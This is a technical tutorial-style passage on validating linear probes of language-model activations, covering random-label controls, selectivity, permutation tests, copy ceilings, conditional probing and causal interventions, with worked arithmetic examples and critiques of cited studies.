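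The test sets were also small. The probe for the final answer had 203 training problems and 51 test problems. All the reported accuracies for the next operation are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 or 60 test examples and a standard error of five to seven points on the 80.0% accuracy. The lead over the majority baseline is too large to be explained by sampling error, but differences of a few points between registers would not be.

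Shuffling labels one example at a time does not detect one of the most common errors, putting related examples in both the training and test sets. Suppose a problem contributes ten states, eight for training and two for testing. On the real labels, the probe can score well by recognising the problem. If the researcher shuffles each state's label separately, the ten labels become unrelated, so recognising the problem no longer helps and the control stays at chance. To detect the error, the researcher has to give all ten states the label of one other problem.

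For values that change along a sequence, Jiang built a control by giving each sequence the full list of labels from another sequence. Each label kept its position, so position alone predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones. Jiang repeated the shuffle ten times across three training runs of each model.

| Task | Uniform chance | Best guess from position | Shuffled labels | Real labels |
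|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | 99.97–100% |
| Bracket depth | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| Product of permutations | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% for the transformer, close to 100% for the others |

Knowing only the position raises the accuracy of the best guess at bracket depth from 9.1% to 24.2%, partly because depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, which rules out about half of the possible depths. A control task that ignored position would have set the baseline too low.

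Jiang calls this comparison selectivity too. But the test sequences were not in the training set, so no probe could have memorised their shuffled labels, and the control doesn't measure how much the probes could have memorised. It does show that the split was clean and that position doesn't explain the scores.

### Choosing the type

A fixed random-label control for a computed value can use several types.

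| Type | What a high control score shows | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Token at the probed position | The probe can identify the token and store a label for it | Values that depend mostly on one token, such as parts of speech |
| One operand | The probe can read that operand | Values that one operand partly predicts, such as a carry |
| Operand pair | The probe can store a table of results | Sums, products and other functions of two inputs |
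| Position in the text | The probe can tell where a state comes from | Probes that share weights across positions |

The type should be the input a lookup table would need to return the real label. For a sum of two digits, the type is the pair of digits. If the network might treat 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 alike, both orders should count as one type.

A lookup table for the running total after eight terms would need all eight terms as its key. The same eight terms hardly ever recur together, so a complete table isn't a concern. The control should instead target partial shortcuts, such as relying on the last term or the position.

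A control based on a single operand assigns random labels to only ten digits, so any probe that can read the digit can learn the labels. The control score may be close to 100% even for a very small probe, so selectivity can be near zero or negative even when the probe does well on the real labels. The control score should be reported as a measure of whether the operand is readable.

The random labels should have the same class frequencies as the real ones. Permuting the real labels among the types is the simplest way to ensure this. If a researcher instead drew a random digit independently for each of the ten values of an operand, only 6.5 different digits would appear on average, and the control would have fewer classes than the real task. Some random tables are also easier to fit than others, so the control needs several draws.

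Everything else should stay the same, including the split, the standardisation and the stopping rule. The penalty can be either reused from the real probe or tuned again. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the penalty selected for the real probe in each fold, which measures how well that probe memorises. Tuning the penalty again on the control labels would measure how well the best probe of this kind memorises, and would usually give a higher control score and lower selectivity.

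### One hundred operand pairs under two splits

This example again uses the problem a = k − b, b = d1 + d2, but now d1 and d2 are single digits and k is an integer from 100 to 149. A probe reads the state at d2, and its target is the last digit of b, or (d1 + d2) mod 10. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, and each of the ten possible targets belongs to exactly ten of them. Combining every pair with every k gives 5,000 prompts, 50 for each pair.

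The researcher can split these prompts at random, which almost certainly puts every pair in both the training and test data. Or the researcher can hold out whole pairs, keeping both orders of each pair together, so that each fold tests the probe on about 20 new pairs. The table shows the control scores to expect.

| Control | Random split of prompts | Whole pairs held out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among prompts | 10% | 10% |
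| Random digit for each pair | Up to 100% | About 9% |
| Random digit for each value of d1 | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

The informative control under the random split assigns a random digit to each pair. A probe that has memorized these 100 unrelated digits will reproduce them on the test prompts. If a probe scores 95% on both the real sums and the random digits, its score on the real sums is no evidence that the state contains anything more than the identity of the pair.

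With whole pairs held out, the same control can't rise above chance, because the probe has never seen the labels of the test pairs. Its accuracy is slightly below 10% because only 9 of the other 99 pairs (9.1%) share a given pair's label. Subtracting this from the real score gives a large selectivity for any probe that does well on the real task, however much it could have memorised. But memorised sums can't raise the real score under this split either, so the split already prevents the problem that the control was meant to measure. The probe can still learn the random digits for d1, because every value of d1 appears in the training pairs.

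Under the random split, the score on the random table also depends on how the state encodes the digits. If the state has a separate code for each pair, a linear probe with 4,097 weights per class can easily store 100 labels. If the state only adds a code for d1 to a code for d2, the 100 pairs vary along so few directions that the probe has only 19 useful weights per class. By Cover's formula, such a probe could exactly fit fewer than one in ten billion of the possible tables, even with two labels instead of ten. A low control score can therefore result from the state's encoding as well as from the probe's limited capacity.

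The same control task can measure memorisation in one part of a study and not in another. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed language models for five properties of people's actions in short stories, such as whether an action was intentional. For the stories they constructed, they held out one of eight kinds of scenario at a time, so a random label for each kind could not have carried over to the test set. For stories based on real online posts, they used random folds. Each of those stories comes with one question about responsibility and one about blame, so a probe could memorise a story's random label from one question and reuse it on the other if the two were in different folds.

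### Two controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas used one control of each kind on the same probes. Their probes predict whether a copied state leads the model to the correct answer, which is an outcome rather than a computed value. States from early in the reasoning lead to the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position and predicting the usual success rate at that position.

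Their *origin control* gives each position a fixed random label and keeps the overall share of successes the same. Since the same positions occur in every fold, a probe can learn these labels by recognising positions. Their *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. They shuffled separately inside each fold to preserve these rates exactly in both training and test data. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

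| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control scores above 0.5 because position weakly predicts success. A shuffle over all states would have scored about 0.5 and not revealed this effect. The origin control scores far below 1, so the probes could store only rough information about position.

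Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, which is good evidence that the probes detect something besides position. The weakest case was a causal judgement task in Qwen, where the real AUROC was 0.524 and selectivity against the origin control was −0.021. But subtracting two AUROCs is an indirect measure, because each one mixes comparisons between positions with comparisons within a position. It would be more direct to compute the AUROC separately at each position and average the results.

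The transfer experiments show again why types have to recur. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested a probe from one task on another, they dropped the origin control because the random position labels in the first task have no relation to those in the second. They could still use the within-position control, since success rates by position can be similar across tasks. It scored only 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, and average selectivity was 0.145 and 0.123, respectively.

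For arithmetic, shuffling the carry labels only among problems with the same d1 likewise preserves what that digit alone predicts, so a control probe that reads d1 should reach the 75% calculated earlier for a single operand digit. The difference between the real score and this control measures how much the probe gains from information beyond d1.

### Selectivity for regression

Chance is harder to define for R² than for accuracy, because a regression fitted to shuffled labels usually does worse than guessing the mean. Suppose an ordinary least-squares regression has m features and n training examples. On shuffled labels it fits noise and reaches a training R² of about m/n. If the features are roughly normally distributed, its held-out R² is about

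−m / (n − m).

With 1,000 principal components and 4,000 training examples, this gives 0.25 in training and −0.33 on held-out examples. A strong penalty shrinks the weights and brings the held-out value close to 0.

Subtracting a negative control score rewards overfitting. If the control R² is −0.33, a probe with an R² of 0.60 on the real labels would have a selectivity of 0.93, although it leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. It is better to treat a negative control score as 0 in the subtraction and to report the original score alongside the selectivity.

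Ge and colleagues instead reported the correlation between predictions and true values, which was 0.84 for the running total and −0.01 with shuffled labels. A correlation of zero means there is no linear relationship, but correlation does not penalize predictions that are consistently too large or too small. A correlation of 0.84 means that R² was at most 0.71.

Liétard and colleagues used a ratio for their regressions, which predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries. They defined the *probe error reduction* as

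1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task),

where the control error is the average over ten permutations of the targets. A value of 1 means no error, 0 means no improvement over permuted targets, and a negative value means that the probe did worse on the real task.

For the coordinates of cities, the linear probes of Liétard and colleagues reached error reductions between 0.36 and 0.56, but the average error in the coordinate experiments was still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. For the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the linear probes, 0.372, even though its error on the real task was the largest. Liétard and colleagues attribute this to an unusually high control error. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, had an error reduction of −0.242.

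The ratio has the same problem with overfitting as subtraction. In the example with 1,000 components, the control's squared error is 1.33 times the variance, so a probe with an R² of 0.60 gets an error reduction of 0.70. Even a probe with an R² of −0.20, which is worse than guessing the mean, gets a reduction of 0.10. If the control always predicts the mean, the ratio for squared error is R². Reporting both errors lets readers see where a high ratio comes from.

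For classification, the error is 1 minus the accuracy, and the ratio becomes

(real accuracy − control accuracy) / (1 − control accuracy).

Error reduction helps when tasks have different numbers of classes. In Jiang's results, perfect probes have a selectivity of 50 points on parity and 76 points on bracket depth. These differ only because chance is higher for parity, and the error reduction is 1 for both. For the transformer's permutation products, it is 0.93.

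### A permutation test for the whole table

Selectivity has no built-in threshold for when a difference is too large to be luck. A permutation test provides one by refitting the probe on many shuffled versions of the labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be 0. With 20 shuffles, the smallest p is 1/21, or 0.048. Jiang used the same formula to compare ablations of probe directions with ablations of 500 random directions, which gives a minimum of about 0.002.

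A table with 192 combinations of layer and position needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because some probes will look good by chance. One option is to require p to be at most 0.05/192 for the best probe, which takes at least 3,839 shuffles. A more efficient method is to record the highest score in the whole table for each shuffle and compare every real score with these maxima.

```
real[layer, role] = score of each probe on the real labels
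repeat N times:
    new = labels permuted among the groups
    for each layer and role:
        s[layer, role] = score of the same probe, refitted on new
    top = highest value in s; add it to the list of maxima
for each layer and role:
    p = (1 + number of maxima >= real[layer, role]) / (1 + N)
```

Each round has to use the same permutation for all layers and positions. Neighbouring layers then give similar scores on the shuffled labels, as they do on the real ones, and the correction is no stricter than necessary. If the researcher used the labels to choose the penalty, each round has to repeat that choice, so fixing the penalty in advance takes much less compute. If the table includes targets with different class frequencies, the researcher should first convert each score to the number of standard deviations from its own shuffled mean. Otherwise the target with the highest chance level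 would supply nearly all the maxima.

With five folds, one table takes 960 fits, so 999 shuffles take almost a million. Researchers can cut this by using 99 shuffles, which still allows a p-value of 0.01, or by using a least-squares probe with an L2 penalty. Its weights are

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY,

where Z contains the standardised activations and Y the labels. The expensive part, the inverse, doesn't depend on the labels, so each fold needs it only once for all the shuffles.

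When whole pairs are held out, the permutation test also has to shuffle labels among pairs rather than among prompts. In the example with 100 pairs, the probe may give the same answer to all 50 prompts of a pair, so the 5,000 prompts effectively provide only 100 independent results. Shuffling among pairs gives chance scores around 10% with a standard deviation of up to 3 points, and an accuracy of 13% is then unremarkable. Shuffling among prompts gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which makes the same accuracy look highly significant.

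Mehrafarin and Konstas dealt with the same problem when they tested whether probes transfer better between tasks that require the same type of reasoning. Their 600 task pairs came from only 25 tasks, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the one they observed.

A small p-value shows only that the states and the labels are related. When the label is a carry, a probe that reads one operand digit would easily get a small p-value.

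### A filled-in report

The table below shows what a complete report could contain for the last digit of d1 + d2, read at the token d2 in a 32-layer model. The results are invented for illustration. In practice, one split is enough if the claim depends on only one.

Under the random split, selectivity against the pair control is 34.1 points, which shows that the real sums are much easier to learn than a random table. With whole pairs held out, selectivity is 71.8 points, but this only measures how far accuracy is above chance. The probe's 81.0% accuracy on the held-out pairs is the stronger result. The negative values for d1 mean that the digit is easier to read than the sum.

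| Item | Random split of prompts | Whole pairs held out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the real labels | 96.4% | 81.0% |
| 95% interval, from resampling pairs | 94.8–97.9% | 73–88% |
| Majority rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Labels shuffled among prompts, mean of 20 | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Random digit for each pair, mean of 999 | 62.3% | 9.2% |
| Random digit for each value of d1, mean of 20 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
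| Selectivity against the pair control | 34.1 points | 71.8 points (doesn't test memorising) |
| Selectivity against the d1 control | −2.6 points | −17.8 points |
| Permutations of the pair labels | 999 | 999 |
| 95th percentile of the highest score among 192 probes | 70% | 18% |
| p, corrected for 192 probes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Data | 5,000 prompts, 100 pairs, 5 folds | The same |
| Layer | 12, chosen on separate prompts | The same |
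| Probe | Least-squares classifier, L2 penalty λ = 100 fixed in advance, standardised activations | The same |

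## Whether the probe is only reading the inputs

A linear probe can be highly selective even when the network has only copied its inputs, because the probe can add two copied digits itself. To detect this, researchers need baselines that contain the inputs but none of the network's computation.

### A sum from two copies

Suppose linear readouts recover the digits a and b from the state h, so that p·h = a and q·h = b. Such readouts exist even if the network gives every digit its own arbitrary code, as long as these codes are linearly independent. Now give class c of the probe the weights c(p + q) and the constant −c²/2. Its score is

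c·a + c·b − c²/2 = (a + b)²/2 − (a + b − c)²/2.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the second is zero only when c = a + b, so the correct sum always scores highest. For the digits 3 and 2, class 5 scores 12.5, while classes 4 and 6 each score 12. The probe therefore identifies every sum even though the network has not done the addition.

A carry is even simpler, because a + b − 9.5 is positive exactly when the two digits add up to at least 10. In longer numbers, the tens column produces a carry when the last two digits of each number, read as two-digit numbers, add up to at least 100. That total is a weighted sum of four digits, so a linear classifier can again find the carry from copies of the digits alone. Carries in higher columns are harder to learn in practice, because a difference of 1 in the units column can decide them.

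### Why the units digit is different

The units digit of a sum isn't a linear function of the operands, and no probe can read it perfectly from separate copies. The pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give the units digit 0, while (0, 5) and (5, 0) both give 5. Let D(a, b) be the probe's score for class 0 minus its score for class 5. If the state only adds a code for a to a code for b, D has the form g(a) + h(b), with any constant absorbed into g. It follows that

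D(0, 0) + D(5, 5) = D(0, 5) + D(5, 0).

The probe gets the first two pairs right only if the left side is positive, and the other two only if the right side is negative, so no choice of weights works. The same contradiction prevents a linear classifier from computing XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The same argument applies to b = d1 ± d2 when the prompts contain both signs, since 3 + 2 and 6 − 1 both give 5, while 3 + 1 and 6 − 2 both give 4. A probe that reads separate copies of d1, d2 and the sign will make some errors, even if every result is a single digit.

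### The copy ceiling

The *copy ceiling* is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on one-hot codes of the input digits. Each code is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the digit's value. Any function of one digit is a linear function of its one-hot code, so the ceiling covers every way the network might store the digits separately. If a probe on the activations does much better, the activations contain some combination of the inputs.

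A linear probe on the one-hot inputs can reach 100% accuracy for a plain sum or a carry, so no probe accuracy for these values could show that the network computed anything. For the units digit, the input probe's accuracy depends on how it is trained. Hand-chosen weights can get 75 of the 100 digit pairs right by treating the ten classes as the sums from 5 to 14. But a probe trained with cross-entropy on all 100 pairs equally often reaches only 10%, because all ten units digits are equally common for every value of a and every value of b. The average one-hot code is therefore identical for every class, and the loss is lowest when the probe's output doesn't depend on its inputs.

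The two probes should therefore use the same problems, the same loss and the same splits. If filtering removes some pairs more often than others, the ceiling can rise well above chance, so the researcher has to recompute it afterward.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a weakness in subtracting a baseline's score from the score on the activations, a practice for which they cite *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). The activations may contain what the baseline lacks and lack what the baseline contains. They propose training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the activations:

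gain = score(B and h) − score(B).

The difference can be large. Suppose a state holds only the carry from a + b, and the target is the units digit.

| Probe's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The state | 19% |
| One-hot codes of a and b | 10% |
| Both | 100% |

The state's contribution is 9 points by simple subtraction and 90 by conditional probing. The conditional probe receives a, b and the state, so it can compute a + b − 10 × carry, which is the units digit. The larger figure is fair because the network has computed the carry, which is the non-linear step, but the state does not contain the units digit itself. A conditional gain shows that the activations add useful information to the inputs, but that information may be a different value from the one the researcher is looking for.

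Hewitt and colleagues define the gain in terms of *usable information*. For a family V of allowed probes, H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach when it predicts Y from R. The conditional gain is then

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

Restricting the probes to a family is essential for intermediate values because the inputs determine b completely. With unlimited probes, the first term would be zero and no network could add any information.

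The method also helps compare the two ELMo layers that accuracy and selectivity ranked in opposite orders. With the word vectors as a simple baseline, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech and the second had 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of it came from easier access to the word itself. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the part that the word vectors couldn't supply persisted into much deeper layers.

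Merin describes the copy ceiling as a conditional probe with the inputs as its baseline, but subtracts the ceiling from the state's own score, which is closer to the simple version. The two methods agree if the state also holds clean copies of every input. Otherwise, the subtraction can miss a combined value, as it nearly does in the table.

### Untrained networks and text-only baselines

The *untrained-network baseline* applies the same probe to the same architecture with random weights. Even random attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the attention weights are nearly uniform, the state at a later token contains roughly the average of the earlier tokens' vectors. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions rarely overlap much, so a probe can often recover from this average which digits occurred, and therefore their sum. Their order is harder to recover, so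 a − b should be less readable than a + b.

If the probe beats this baseline, training made the value easier to read. That doesn't show that the network computes the value, because training may only have made attention copy the operands more cleanly. Several random initialisations are better than one. Researchers should also say whether they randomised the token vectors or kept the trained ones.

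A *text-only baseline* trains a classifier on features of the prompt, such as its length or word counts, without running the network. In arithmetic, the copy ceiling is one such baseline. In natural language, no short list of inputs determines the label, so any such classifier covers only some of the possible shortcuts. Yu and colleagues, for example, constructed stories with labels such as whether an action was intentional. To reduce shortcuts, they varied the wording, randomised names and genders, and avoided naming the property in the story. A word-count classifier tested on the same held-out kinds of scenario would measure how much the wording still reveals about the label.

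### When the dataset determines the label

The input text can be enough to predict the label perfectly when each class comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems each from a test of deductive logic, a science test they labelled inductive, and a test of choosing the best explanation, which they labelled abductive. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B at layer 32 of 40 identified the "reasoning mode" of every problem. A probe for the source dataset was also 100% accurate, because the two sets of labels are the same.

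Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the whole separation came from task format.

The first result supports only the narrower conclusion that the original 100% is not evidence of distinct reasoning modes. The fall to chance adds little, because the regression practically guaranteed it. Removing the source subtracts each dataset's average activation. Since each dataset is one reasoning mode, all classes then have the same average, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy has no signal to learn from. The copy ceiling for the units digit is 10% for the same reason. A real representation of reasoning mode would have disappeared too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine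 signal, and leave to future work a version that removes only option count and length.

Their other checks on format are less clear. The probe still separated the two datasets with four-option problems almost perfectly, so option count can't be the only cue. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options and take this as evidence that the feature is easy to exploit, but 33.3% is chance. Such a classifier should score 66.7%, because only the abductive problems have two options, so it should get all of those right and half of the rest.

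Sahoo and colleagues also tried to steer the model from one mode to another on up to 15 problems it had got wrong. The chosen direction corrected 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286), but a test this small could easily miss a real effect. A better design, which they also recommend, would take different types of reasoning from a single dataset with a uniform format.

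### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a single-author preprint, examines both ways a probe can mislead. Merin fixed the decision rules for most of the studies in advance and lists the analyses that were added later.

In the first part, Merin tested whether probes can find a value that needs no computation, a digit copied from a word problem. Merin made ten versions of each problem that differ only in the last digit of one number. Any two versions form a *minimal pair*, so a difference between their states at a later token can come only from that digit. The *minimal-pair probe* subtracts the average of the ten states from each one before reading the digit. This removes everything the versions share, such as the story and the other numbers. The test problems came from templates that were not used to train the probe.

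The table gives accuracy at the last prompt token, where chance is 0.10. The Ouro models are looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers up to four times.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe, 77 questions | Best ordinary probe, most training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249) |
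| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249) |

The digit is present in all four models, but an ordinary probe mostly misses it, mainly, it seems, because the digit has a small effect on the state. In Ouro-1.4B, changing the digit moves the state only 5–7% as much as changing the question does, and along directions in which the state already varies a lot between questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the digit with a random word changes the state more, and ordinary probes score 0.24 to 0.74 at reading the word.

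A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the wording varies. The problem is much smaller for prompts that differ only in their numbers. In bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe scored 0.96 to 1.00 on both operands. The minimal-pair probe can show that a digit is present, but it can't replace the ordinary probe, because it needs all ten versions of a question and so can't read a single new prompt.

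The same experiments also give a reason to doubt that a successful probe has found a computed value. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to each problem and varied a number or a colour word in it. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe decoded the varied word at the last token with an accuracy of at least 0.96. If even irrelevant words can be decoded there, the operands can be too, and a probe for a computed value may be using them instead of the value itself.

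### Five tests for a computed value

To separate copied values from computed ones, Merin varies the operands together, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed and applies five tests.

1. **More than copies.** The probe has to beat the copy ceiling. This shows that the network has combined the operands in some way.
2. **Following the operation.** Each problem has a twin that swaps plus for minus. A computed value should change from a + b to a − b.
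3. **More than mixing.** The result of the swap has to exceed what synthetic states produce when they mix the operands at random.
4. **Rank.** The candidate is compared with every other combination of the inputs. This test is only descriptive.
5. **Use.** An intervention replaces the candidate value in the state and checks whether the output changes.

The second test is necessary because a network can combine digits without computing the required result. At the end of bare addition questions, a linear probe on Ouro-1.4B's state beat the copy ceiling by more for a − b (0.46) than for a + b (0.37), although every question asked for a sum. A linear probe can read many functions of two digits from a non-linear mixture of them.

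The final version of the swap first removes the copies from the states by regression. It then measures what share of the remaining variance the class averages of a + b and a − b explain. If D₊ is the lead of a + b on plus problems and D₋ is the lead of a − b on minus problems, the statistic is

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

A fixed preference for sums raises D₊ and lowers D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out. The ratio I/N must reach 0.30, where N is the average share of the value that each problem needs. Merin set this threshold by multiplying 0.19, the largest ratio in 420 sets of synthetic mixtures, by 1.5 and rounding up.

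I and N can both be small, as they were for Ouro-1.4B on word problems of the form a + b − c and a − b − c. Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.006 of the remaining variance on plus problems and a − b explained 0.004. On minus problems, a + b explained 0.001 and a − b explained 0.008. These shares give I = 0.0045 and N = 0.007, a ratio of 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded shares). The state passes the test, but a + b also equals the answer plus c, so the network may have formed the answer first and mixed it with a copy of c. We can't distinguish that mixture from a directly computed a + b by changing the probe's labels.

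### A swap that failed its own control

Merin's first version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance. Merin checked it on Qwen2.5-7B, one token before the model wrote b. The model wrote b correctly in 91% of problems. It must have nearly finished computing b by that token, so a working test should detect the computation there. The accuracy swap failed this check, giving I = 0.017, below its threshold of 0.05.

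Probe accuracy was saturated because the state identified the operand pair so clearly. Probes read four random functions of the pair at 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, as accurately as a + b and a − b, so accuracy could not show whether the state represented the sum or difference more strongly than a random function. Shares of variance still differed, because b explained more of the variance in the activity than a random function did.

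The replacement swap passed on two new tasks, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B, and gave no false positives in 420 new sets of synthetic mixtures. The Mistral test was a substitute, added after a smaller Qwen model fell just short of the required accuracy. In small transformers trained from scratch, the swap also gave a positive result at positions where the value was readable but unused, and in one of 270 synthetic cases. A positive result therefore indicates that a value following the operation is present, but only the fifth test examines whether the model uses it.

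Without the control, the first swap would have counted as evidence that the model doesn't compute b. Any negative result needs a similar check on a value the network is known to compute.

### A country that the model never names

The fifth test replaces only part of a state. Merin calls this a *clamp*. If the columns of U span the directions that distinguish the candidate's values, and h′ is the state from another prompt, the clamp changes h to

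h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

Before doing so, it removes from U the directions that encode the copied inputs. Otherwise the clamp could change the answer by replacing an operand.

Merin tested it in Qwen2.5-7B with prompts that ask for the capital of the country a given city is in. The model has to identify the country but never writes it. The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model answered correctly for every city.

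| | At the city's name | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 |
| Answers changed by replacing the whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Answers changed by the clamp | 79% | 0% |
| Answers changed by clamping random directions | 0% | 0% |

Here a change means that the model gave the capital of the other city's country. The probe can read the country about equally well at both positions, but at the layers tested, only the state at the city's name affects the answer. Clamping shows this difference, and its results agree with those from replacing the whole state, a test that doesn't depend on having found the right directions.

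However, this case is easy because a country is different from a city's name, so removing the copied name left 99% of the directions for the country intact. A sum overlaps much more with its operands. In the Ouro problems, clamping a + b changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses a + b there.

### What Kudo and colleagues claim

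Kudo and colleagues conclude that language models compute each sub-answer of a multi-step arithmetic problem as they write their reasoning, not while reading the problem. They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a variable as resolved at the first position where the best layer's accuracy exceeded 90%. For Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problem, the best accuracy before the written reasoning was 50.5% for the sub-answer b and 17.9% for the answer. Both accuracies rose to nearly 100% during the reasoning. Nine models showed the same pattern, and thresholds from 85% to 95% mostly gave the same result.

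The argument depends heavily on the 90% threshold, because an accuracy of 50.5% is far above chance. One of the paper's own comparisons suggests that the early signal comes largely from the inputs. Some problems contained an extra equation that the answer didn't depend on. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted this unneeded value with 43.7% accuracy and the needed sub-answer with 47.7% accuracy. One would expect a larger gap if the probe's accuracy reflected computation towards the answer, unless the model computes both values.

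Their patching experiments are stronger evidence. Replacing states in the problem statement had almost no effect on the sub-answer that Qwen2.5-7B wrote, but replacing states in the equation just before the sub-answer did affect it. However, the written reasoning repeats the equation for b, so the model can compute b again from that text. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't rely on an early value of b, but doesn't rule out that one exists.

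### Re-testing the claim

Merin repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher probe scores before the reasoning, 0.64 for b and 0.32 for the answer. The model had combined the operands beyond what copying alone could explain, but the operation swap was inconclusive. The state matched the difference better than the sum on both plus and minus problems. In the control, the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote b, so the pattern doesn't show that b is absent.

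Patching can mislead, as it did in a shorter format where the model writes b without first repeating its equation. Replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs, but it worked by replacing an operand, the copied digit d2. Replacing only the directions of d2 also changed the written b in 96% of pairs, while replacing b's own directions, without the copy, changed it in 2%.

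When the model answered directly, without any written steps, readability and influence came apart.

| Position | Accuracy for b | Whole state | Copied digit only | b without the copy and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of b's equation | 0.63 | 86% | 83% | 1% |
| Last prompt token | 0.58 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Just before the answer | 0.74 | 85% | 24% | 3% |

The last three columns give the share of pairs in which replacing the named part of the state produced the other problem's answer. The last column is weak evidence because removing the copy and the answer left only 35–54% of b's directions. In small trained models, a clamp that lost this much could miss a value that the model certainly used.

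Merin therefore added a test that doesn't use directions. It takes two problems with the same answer but different values of k and b, such as 1 + (3 + 1) = 5 and 0 + (3 + 2) = 5. It replaces the first problem's whole state with the second's, after every layer, at all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer digit. If those tokens carried b on its own, the model would combine k = 1 from the first problem with b = 5 from the second and answer 6. This happened in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing the state at the operand's own token had the predicted effect in 88–90%.

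Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the five tokens contain a finished answer, because replacing an answer with an identical one has no effect. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. That token contains some relevant information, but it could be the answer, b together with k, or copies of the operands.

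For direct answers, these results fit one part of Kudo and colleagues' claim, that the model doesn't carry b by itself beyond b's equation. The results come from one model and a narrow set of single-digit problems that it answered correctly. When the model writes out its reasoning, Merin's tests can't determine whether it holds b before it starts.

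## Whether the model uses the value it holds

Only an intervention can show whether later layers use a value that a probe reads. Researchers either remove the value and check whether the model still answers correctly, or replace it with the value from another problem and check whether the answer changes to match. Both methods can mislead, because removal may leave the value readable and replacement may change the answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

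### Digits in another base

*Represented Is Not Computed*, by Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat, contains an unusually clean example of values that a probe can read but the model doesn't pass on. Darade and Thorat trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N/B^D is 18.75. Rounding down gives 18, and 18 mod 16 is 2. Someone solving this on paper would compute B^D, the quotient and the rounded quotient, so these were the intermediate values to look for.

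Three copies of a ten-layer model, trained with different random seeds on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training. Linear regressions on the residual stream predicted every step of the formula.

| Target | Best R² | Where | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | Token for D, after the first layer | 0.25 |
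| N/B^D | 0.96 | Token for D, after the third layer | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | 0.96 | Token for D, after the third layer | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | Second output position, after the last layer | 0.33 |

The last column is a weak baseline because it represents each input as a single number. One-hot codes of the digits, as in the copy ceiling, would fit at least as well and probably better. The untrained networks are a more informative baseline. Probes could read the intermediate values from them fairly well, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the quotients, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the initial R² and 1.

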